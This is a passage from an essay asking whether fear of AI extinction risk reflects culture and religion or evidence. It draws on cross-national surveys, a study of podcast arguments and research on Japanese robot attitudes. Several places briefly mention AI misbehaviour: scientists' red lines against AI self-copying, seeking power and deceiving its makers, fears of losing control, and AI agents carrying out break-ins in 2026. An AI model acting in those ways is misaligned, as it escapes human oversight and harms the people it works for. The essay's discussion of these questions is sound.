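Even an unbroken record of failed predictions of human extinction is weaker evidence than it seems, because only survivors can check it. Suppose people had made 200 such predictions, each with a 1% chance of coming true. The chance that all 200 would fail is only about 13%, but anyone alive to check the list would be certain to find 200 failures, just as if the predictions had never had any chance of coming true. Cegłowski's joke about the bomb test, that the physicists must have been right because his audience is there to hear about it, has the same limitation. The audience's presence proves that the atmosphere didn't burn, but it doesn't show how risky the test was, because nobody could have heard the joke if the atmosphere had burned.

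Some philosophers answer that survival is still informative. A prisoner who survives a firing squad may reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he couldn't have noticed if they had killed him. The problem also applies only to predictions of events that would leave no witnesses. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return in 1844. People would have been around to see it, so the failed prediction counts fully against Miller's method.

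Finally, some warnings turn out false because people heed them. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but the people repent and God spares the city, so a list of failed prophecies would include his.

### Diagnosing the calm

Psychology can explain calm about AI just as it can explain fear. A person who dismisses Coxon may be in denial, as terror management theory predicts, or unable to imagine the effects of what humans can make, which is Anders's "Promethean gap". Investors in AI have financial reasons to dismiss the danger, and everyone else would prefer not to worry.

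Calm about AI has religious origins too. Löwith originally argued against confidence in the future, and the belief that technology will turn out well in the end closely resembles trust in providence. Geraci's and Torres's evidence about AI enthusiasts supports the same conclusion.

Moynihan traces both camps to the same Christian tradition, whose writers long associated spiritual perfection with death and disagreed about how to respond. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching perfection too quickly. The medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit tried to become godlike at once by rejecting every moral restraint, and Moynihan calls them the "spiritual accelerationists of their day". The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin welcomed the prospect that a higher intelligence would push humanity aside. If the same tradition produced both the wish to slow down and the wish to speed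 up, it can't show which is right. Moynihan adds that people who expose secular religions usually assume they are free of religious residue themselves, but he thinks nobody is.

One diagnosis may still be more accurate than the other. Fear could depend heavily on culture while calm depends on evidence, or the other way round, and researchers would have to find out which. But a commentator who diagnoses only the other side has learned nothing about AI. In the worked example, a fair-minded person would disregard both the calm of people who would have been calm anyway and the alarm of people who would have been alarmed anyway, then look at whatever evidence was left.

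### Where the arguments actually part

If the disagreement over AI were fundamentally religious, one might expect the two sides to differ mainly in their values, as believers and unbelievers do about how to live. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for where the two sides' stated arguments diverge. They posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

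They used 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features very long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives. Two AI models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately broke down what each guest said about AI's risks into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values. They also filled in premises that speakers had left unsaid, including more than 40% of the value premises. Two people checked 200 of the resulting arguments and found nothing invented.

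Koçak and colleagues' analysis produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 were about existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs by the same speaker. Of the 9,182 pairs, 7,526 contradicted each other. They searched these for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others, and compared them with how often each type of premise came up.

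| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The small remainder were about definitions. About two-thirds of the root disagreements were therefore about how AI works and what it will do. In one pair, the optimistic computer scientist Yann LeCun and the pessimistic Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

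The method can detect disagreements about values when they exist. In the debate about AI companions, a third of the disagreements were about values, such as whether comfort from a machine counts as human connection. That share was higher than expected, but not by a statistically significant amount, and this was the smallest of the debates.

The thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions, and guests on one podcast aren't typical of the public. Koçak and colleagues also say that they studied what people argued, not why. A defender of the cultural reading could therefore reply that culture acts earlier, by making some claims about causes feel more plausible than others. Moynihan would probably agree that it sometimes does. But researchers can test a claim about causes wherever it came from. For example, LeCun predicts that AI assistants will block manipulative AI the way a spam filter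 blocks junk mail, and researchers can build such assistants and see how often they fail.

Koçak and colleagues worry that a dispute that is now mostly about forecasts and causes could become one about identity and values, which evidence would do much less to settle. Telling opponents that they belong to a religion seems likely to bring about that change.

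## Do attitudes to AI follow culture and religion?

Explaining why fear of AI is Western makes sense only if the fear is in fact Western. In a 2023 article for Asia Times, Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent, called it "largely a Western phenomenon" and "virtually absent in Asia", but he cited no surveys. Bing Song makes the narrower claim that existential risk has caused less panic in China. The two claims need different evidence, because someone can welcome AI at work and still think it might kill everyone. Most pollsters ask about attitudes of the first kind, and few ask about existential risk.

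### Benefits, trust and jobs

In 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they agreed with statements such as "products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes Chinese results that Ipsos supplied separately. Overall, 59% saw more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said AI products made them nervous. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half in either country were nervous. North Americans and Europeans tended to be less excited and more nervous.

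The gap can be very large. In the 2024 round, 83% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, compared with 39% of Americans. This is good evidence that Chinese people are keener on AI than Americans.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, covering 5,023 adults in the United States and 28,333 elsewhere. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It interviewed people by phone in most of the richer countries and face to face in most of the poorer ones, and it had no sample in China. The last column of the table, from Ipsos, gives the share who trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly.

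| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Trust government on AI (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 31% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 50% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 39% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% | 42% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 49% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 32% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 65% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 46% |

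Attitudes to AI in Japan and Germany are almost identical. They should be far apart if a Confucian and Buddhist heritage made people calm about AI and a Christian one made them afraid. South Korea has the lowest share of mainly concerned people in the survey, but 77% of South Koreans are at least as concerned as they are excited, so concern is far from absent there.

Some of the apparent calm in India is probably unfamiliarity with AI. The country's three figures add up to only 74%, so about a quarter of the people Pew interviewed there gave no answer. Fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about AI.

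The West is also divided. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, a nine-country survey from August 2025, found that 25% to 28% of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States thought AI would bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 42% in Denmark and 49% in Spain. Spain and Britain share most of the stories and the religion used in cultural readings to explain the fear, so those can't easily explain why Spaniards are so much more positive about AI. Pew found that Spaniards were no less concerned than Britons, though more of them were mainly excited. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), from the market research firm Morning Consult, tracks whether people trust AI brands to do the right thing and similarly finds most of the distrust in the developed English-speaking countries.

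The divide between East and West looks clearer on jobs. According to Stanford HAI, more than 60% of respondents in Japan, South Korea and India expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated, while 67% in the United States and 68% in Canada expected the reverse. But respondents in Nigeria and Mexico, which both have large Christian populations, answered like those in Japan.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these surveys, covered AI at work. It surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. More than 80% of employees in China, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they regularly used AI at work, and similar shares trusted it there. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it regularly and 40% to 48% trusted it. China is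 a Communist state, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are Gulf monarchies, India is mostly Hindu, and nearly everyone in Nigeria is Christian or Muslim. The five have no obvious shared culture, but economists class them all as emerging economies.

### Extinction and loss of control

In October 2023, the polling firm Deltapoll questioned about 1,100 adults online in each of nine countries, including both Asian and Western ones, for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. The survey asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as many AI researchers and company heads had said in a statement they signed that May.

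South Koreans agreed most often, at 56%, and Germans least often, at 40%. No more than 13% disagreed in any country. In nearly all nine countries, more than half of respondents were worried about humans losing control of AI.

In the same survey, more South Koreans said that AI had more benefits than risks than said the reverse. So the country that agreed most about extinction was among the three most favourable to AI in general. It is therefore a mistake to infer from positive answers about AI products and services that Asians don't fear extinction.

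The question is still a weak measure of fear, because people can want to prioritize preventing extinction without thinking extinction is likely. They may also find it awkward to disagree with a sentence that mentions nuclear war.

Many people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't behave as if they were afraid. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken in May and June 2026. Of these, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

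A third approach is to have people compare causes of extinction, and here East and West look much alike. In the nine Western countries YouGov surveyed, 9% to 16% of people put robots or AI among the three most likely causes, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, students at elite Chinese universities also ranked misaligned AI below nuclear war, as well as below natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. The Western figures suggest that people in general find a bomb easier to imagine than a misaligned machine, so the students' ranking may not reflect a particularly Chinese calm about AI.

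The students were concerned about how companies and governments develop AI. They strongly supported regulation, and 60.7% said that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, according to the version of the *Survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum. But elite students are a small and unusual part of China, and the surveys people cite to show that the wider Chinese public is calm about AI largely don't measure its views on extinction.

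In 2026, the British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, loss of human control was among the most common fears, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Americans and Canadians were the most negative about AI's effect on society, followed by the French, the British and the Germans. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

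### What else could explain the differences

GZERO Media links the optimism of poorer countries to hopes of economic growth, which is probably the strongest alternative to a cultural explanation. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, also tended to be the most likely to expect it to help their economies. Someone whose income has tripled during a period of rapid technical change has more reason to expect further gains than a Japanese or Italian worker who has lived through decades of slow growth. Unlike readings based on the *Book of Changes*, growth also explains why Nigeria and Vietnam are both optimistic.

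Wealth alone does not explain why attitudes to AI differ between countries. South Korea and Israel are rich, and Pew found that few people there were mainly concerned about AI. Brazil is much poorer, and 48% of Brazilians were mainly concerned.

Trust in government also varies widely. In the Ipsos survey, 81% of Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 32% of Japanese and 31% of Americans. This fits Singaporeans' enthusiasm for AI and Americans' pessimism about it, and helps to explain why Japan is less enthusiastic than its neighbours. But trust might partly result from liking AI rather than cause it. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI generally have more trust in their country to regulate it, which either explanation would predict.

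Ipsos's figures on trust in government leave out China, where the state controls the press and presents AI as a national project. Chinese people may hear fewer warnings about AI than Americans do, or hesitate to criticize a government priority in a survey. Either would lower the measured fear even if Confucianism had no effect. The size of this reduction can't be estimated from the surveys described here.

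Experience of using AI might make people comfortable with it. Gillespie and colleagues' results fit that idea, since people trust AI most in the countries where they use it most. YouGov's results fit it less well, because opinion differed widely across its nine countries even though between 54% and 71% of people in each had used AI for personal reasons. Japan is also a poor fit, since 53% of Japanese adults had heard a lot about AI, the highest share in Pew's survey, but only 16% were mainly excited about it.

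Online surveys also miss people who are offline, and in poorer countries the people they reach tend to be younger, richer and more urban than the population as a whole. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerians in the Melbourne survey were disproportionately urban and educated. Their attitudes may differ from those of rural or less educated Nigerians. Stanford HAI also points out that the survey's regional pattern of AI use at work contrasts with data on whole populations, where use rises with national income.

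Two polls on roughly the same question can produce very different results. Pew found that 89% of Indians trust their country to regulate AI effectively, while Ipsos found that 65% trust their government to regulate it responsibly. That 24-point gap is larger than many of the differences between countries that commentators attribute to culture. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, choose the sample and time the survey.

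Finally, people in different countries use the same scale differently. Chuansheng Chen and colleagues showed in 1995 that Japanese and Chinese students chose the middle of a rating scale more often than American students did, while the Americans chose the extremes more often. In Pew's survey, South Korea and Japan have the highest shares of people choosing the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited". Some of these people may be as worried as Americans who pick "more concerned". A preference for middle answers can't explain the 83% agreement in China in the Ipsos survey, but a tendency to agree with whatever statement the interviewer reads out might account for some of it.

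Few studies adjust for any of this. Gillespie and colleagues checked age and education, and the differences between countries remained, so young graduates in the sample can't fully explain them. But this check leaves out growth, trust, censorship and how people use rating scales. Pew, Ipsos and the nine-country safety survey report national percentages, which can't separate culture from anything else that differs between nations.

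Some smaller studies look at individuals. According to the literature review in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), one comparison using standard measures of national culture found that individual differences shaped views of AI more than cultural context did. The review also cites a study which found that more neurotic people feared AI more in both China and Germany, though acceptance of it differed between the two countries. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) also compares Germany and China, and asked people to rate the risks and benefits of many imagined futures. Germans were more cautious, as predicted. But the researchers chose the two countries because participants were easy to recruit there, so many factors besides culture could explain the result.

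Rapid changes in opinion are also hard to explain by culture. Between 2024 and 2025, nervousness about AI rose by 14 percentage points in India, the largest increase in the Ipsos survey. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of Germans who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 12 points. Neither country's religious or literary traditions changed in that time. Culture might still set a country's initial attitude, but opinion evidently shifts easily from there.

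Attitudes to AI can also differ more within a country than between countries. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of American AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of American adults. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 are mainly excited about AI, compared with only 15% of those aged 50 or over. Someone who met only young Israelis could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about Jewish culture from someone who met only older ones.

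### Whether Japanese people love robots

Long before ChatGPT, people made much the same argument about Japan and robots. The Japanese supposedly loved robots because they grew up with the friendly robot Astro Boy and with Shinto, in which objects can have spirits, while Westerners grew up with *Frankenstein*.

Christoph Bartneck and colleagues checked this in a study published in 2007. They gave 467 people in seven countries a 14-question scale of negative attitudes towards robots. The questions covered interacting with robots, robots' influence on society, and robots with emotions. About half the participants came from universities, and the rest from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests.

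Members of the Aibo communities unsurprisingly liked robots more than the university participants did. A researcher who recruited enthusiasts in one country and ordinary students in another could easily have mistaken this difference for a cultural one.

People might also be too polite, or too proud of their country's robots, to admit to disliking them. Karl MacDorman and colleagues therefore added an implicit measure to their 2009 comparison of academic staff at an American university and a Japanese one. In this kind of test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and they are faster when two things assigned to the same key are already associated in their minds. Although the Japanese staff had much more experience of robots, both groups associated pleasant things more strongly with humans than with robots, and weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. MacDorman and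 colleagues concluded that attitudes probably don't explain why Japan adopted so many robots, and suggested that its economy and government policy might explain it better.

Neither sample is nationally representative, and people may associate robots with weapons only because of films they have seen. Still, the two studies used different methods to look for a famous cultural difference, and neither found the supposed love of robots.

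Later evidence supports them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, cites research in which Japanese respondents opposed using AI to bring up children or care for people because they thought humans had a moral role in that work. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* describes Japanese opinion in the 2024 Ipsos survey as strikingly pessimistic and looks for reasons. The discussion has thus shifted from explaining Japanese enthusiasm for machines to explaining its absence. Morning Consult's tracking shows trust in AI brands rising in Japan in 2026, so attitudes may be changing again.

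Low expectations aren't the same as fear, and a defender of Krikke could argue that the Japanese are merely unimpressed by AI, which may be true of many of them. But in the nine-country safety survey, 59% of Japanese respondents wanted independent experts to test powerful AI for safety. This was the lowest figure of the nine, but it still suggests that many Japanese people worry about AI.

### Believers and non-believers

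Comparing Christians and atheists in one country avoids many of these problems, because they share a government, an economy and a press. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, part of a report on a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, found that people with no religious affiliation supported developing AI more than Christians did.

The difference remained after adjusting for age, sex, race, education, income, party and experience with computers. In the regression from GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*, having no religion added 0.16 to support, about as much as being male (0.17) or having a college degree (0.18), and about half as much as having programming experience (0.30). Being a born-again Christian made no clear difference. This is a little surprising if end-times teaching drives the unease, since born-again Christians hear the most of it.

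Coelho and colleagues' smaller American survey had a similar result, with more religious people expecting worse consequences from AI surpassing human intelligence. So in the United States, religion seems to go with slightly more wariness of AI. But the members of LessWrong, the group best known for fearing extinction from AI, are overwhelmingly non-religious, so their fear probably has a different cause from religious Americans' unease.

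Those surveys can't show whether religion causes the wariness. Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright studied a related question in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (2023), which reports eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants in all. Some participants thought about God and others did not. All of them then considered recommendations from an AI or a human, on matters ranging from food and entertainment to mutual funds and dental treatment. Those who had thought about God were more willing to consider the AI's advice.

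Karataş and Cutright explain the result by arguing that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advisers. They tested another explanation, that God and AI both seem mysterious, and found no support for it. Data they analyzed from 53,563 people in 21 countries on the use of automated financial advice also fitted their account.

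If anything, this finding is the opposite of what the religious reading of AI fear would suggest. But someone can take an AI's advice about a film and still dread a superintelligence. The experiments also rely on reminding people of God, a method with a mixed history. An earlier experiment suggested that such reminders made people share money more generously with strangers, but Gomes and McCullough found no effect when they repeated it in 2015 with many more participants. After the failed replication of terror management theory in *Many Labs 4*, it is sensible to wait for independent laboratories to repeat Karataş and Cutright's work before relying much on it.

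Comparisons between countries don't support the religious reading either. Nigeria has one of the largest Christian populations in the world, and many of its churches preach vividly about the last days. Yet Nigerians were the most optimistic about AI in the Public First poll, and only 24% of them were mainly concerned in Pew's. Nigeria may not be a fair test of the secularisation thesis, which holds that the fear comes from Christianity *after* people stop believing in God. But on that thesis, the fear should be strongest where Christian belief has declined furthest. Sweden is among the least religious countries in Europe, and 31% of Swedes were mainly concerned, compared with 50% of much more religious Americans.

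### Chinese and Western scientists

Ordinary people in any country may know little about AI, so it helps to check whether specialists divide along the same lines. Their most discussed regional difference is over when AI will surpass humans. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016, those from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task in about 30 years, and those from North America in about 74. This doesn't fit the stereotype well, since if Asian researchers were calmer at the time, they were calmer despite expecting powerful AI sooner.

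Some prominent Chinese scientists have also warned publicly about the dangers of AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI that was used in the nine-country survey. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together to agree on joint warnings.

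At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. An AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power in unauthorized ways, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its makers about any of this. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In Venice that September, participants warned that losing control of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity and asked governments to prepare for emergencies. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025 and called for systems that stay under human control.

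These red lines are close to a list of what a misaligned system would do, according to the technical case. Yao and his colleagues could sign them without sharing Zhao Tingyang's worry about self-aware machines or anyone's view of the Last Judgement.

The statements don't show how common such fears are among Chinese scientists, because the organizers invited people who were already interested in safety, and some signatories may also have had diplomatic reasons to take part. The same is true of their Western colleagues, so the 2023 statement doesn't show that most American engineers expect extinction either. But the signatures do refute the claim that the fear is virtually absent in Asia, at least among the people there who know most about the technology.

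### How to separate culture from its rivals

More surveys of the existing kind won't settle whether attitudes to AI follow culture and religion. They compare 25 or 30 countries that differ in income, growth, government, media and religion all at once, so almost any explanation will fit some of the pattern. A better study would compare people from the same culture who live under different institutions, as well as people from different cultures who share institutions.

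Researchers could first compare ethnic Chinese communities by interviewing representative samples in mainland China, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the United States. If Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions make people calm about AI, these groups should have similar attitudes even though their governments and economies differ. If growth and trust in government matter more, each group's attitudes should be closer to those of other people in the same country. Malaysia would be especially useful because its Malays, Chinese and Indians share a government but mostly belong to different religions.

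Researchers could also test the cultural explanation by studying immigrants' children. The children of Chinese immigrants in California, for example, grow up with American schools, news and films, but often with their parents' values. If the explanation is right, they should be calmer about AI than classmates with the same education and income, and the difference should be larger in families that keep up Chinese traditions. Researchers would have to measure those traditions directly, for instance by asking whether families worship ancestors or read the Chinese classics, rather than infer them from surnames.

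Participants would answer separate questions about benefits, jobs, the likelihood of losing control of AI, and the likelihood of extinction. To correct for differences in how people use the rating scale, they would also read short descriptions of a few invented people, such as a man who thinks about AI once a month and a woman who can't sleep because of it, and rate how worried each one is. If Koreans rate that woman as "somewhat worried" and Americans rate her as "extremely worried", researchers can adjust the answers people give about themselves. In China, researchers would need a way of asking that hides each person's answer from the interviewer and the state.

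An experiment within the survey could show whether culture affects people's initial attitudes to AI or their response to evidence. A random half of the participants would read a plain account of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, with no mention of rebellion or doom, and the rest would read about something else. If cultural groups started with different attitudes but shifted by similar amounts, culture would be affecting the initial attitudes more than the response. If people from one tradition barely shifted, researchers would need to find out whether they distrusted the source, thought the danger manageable, or didn't mind.
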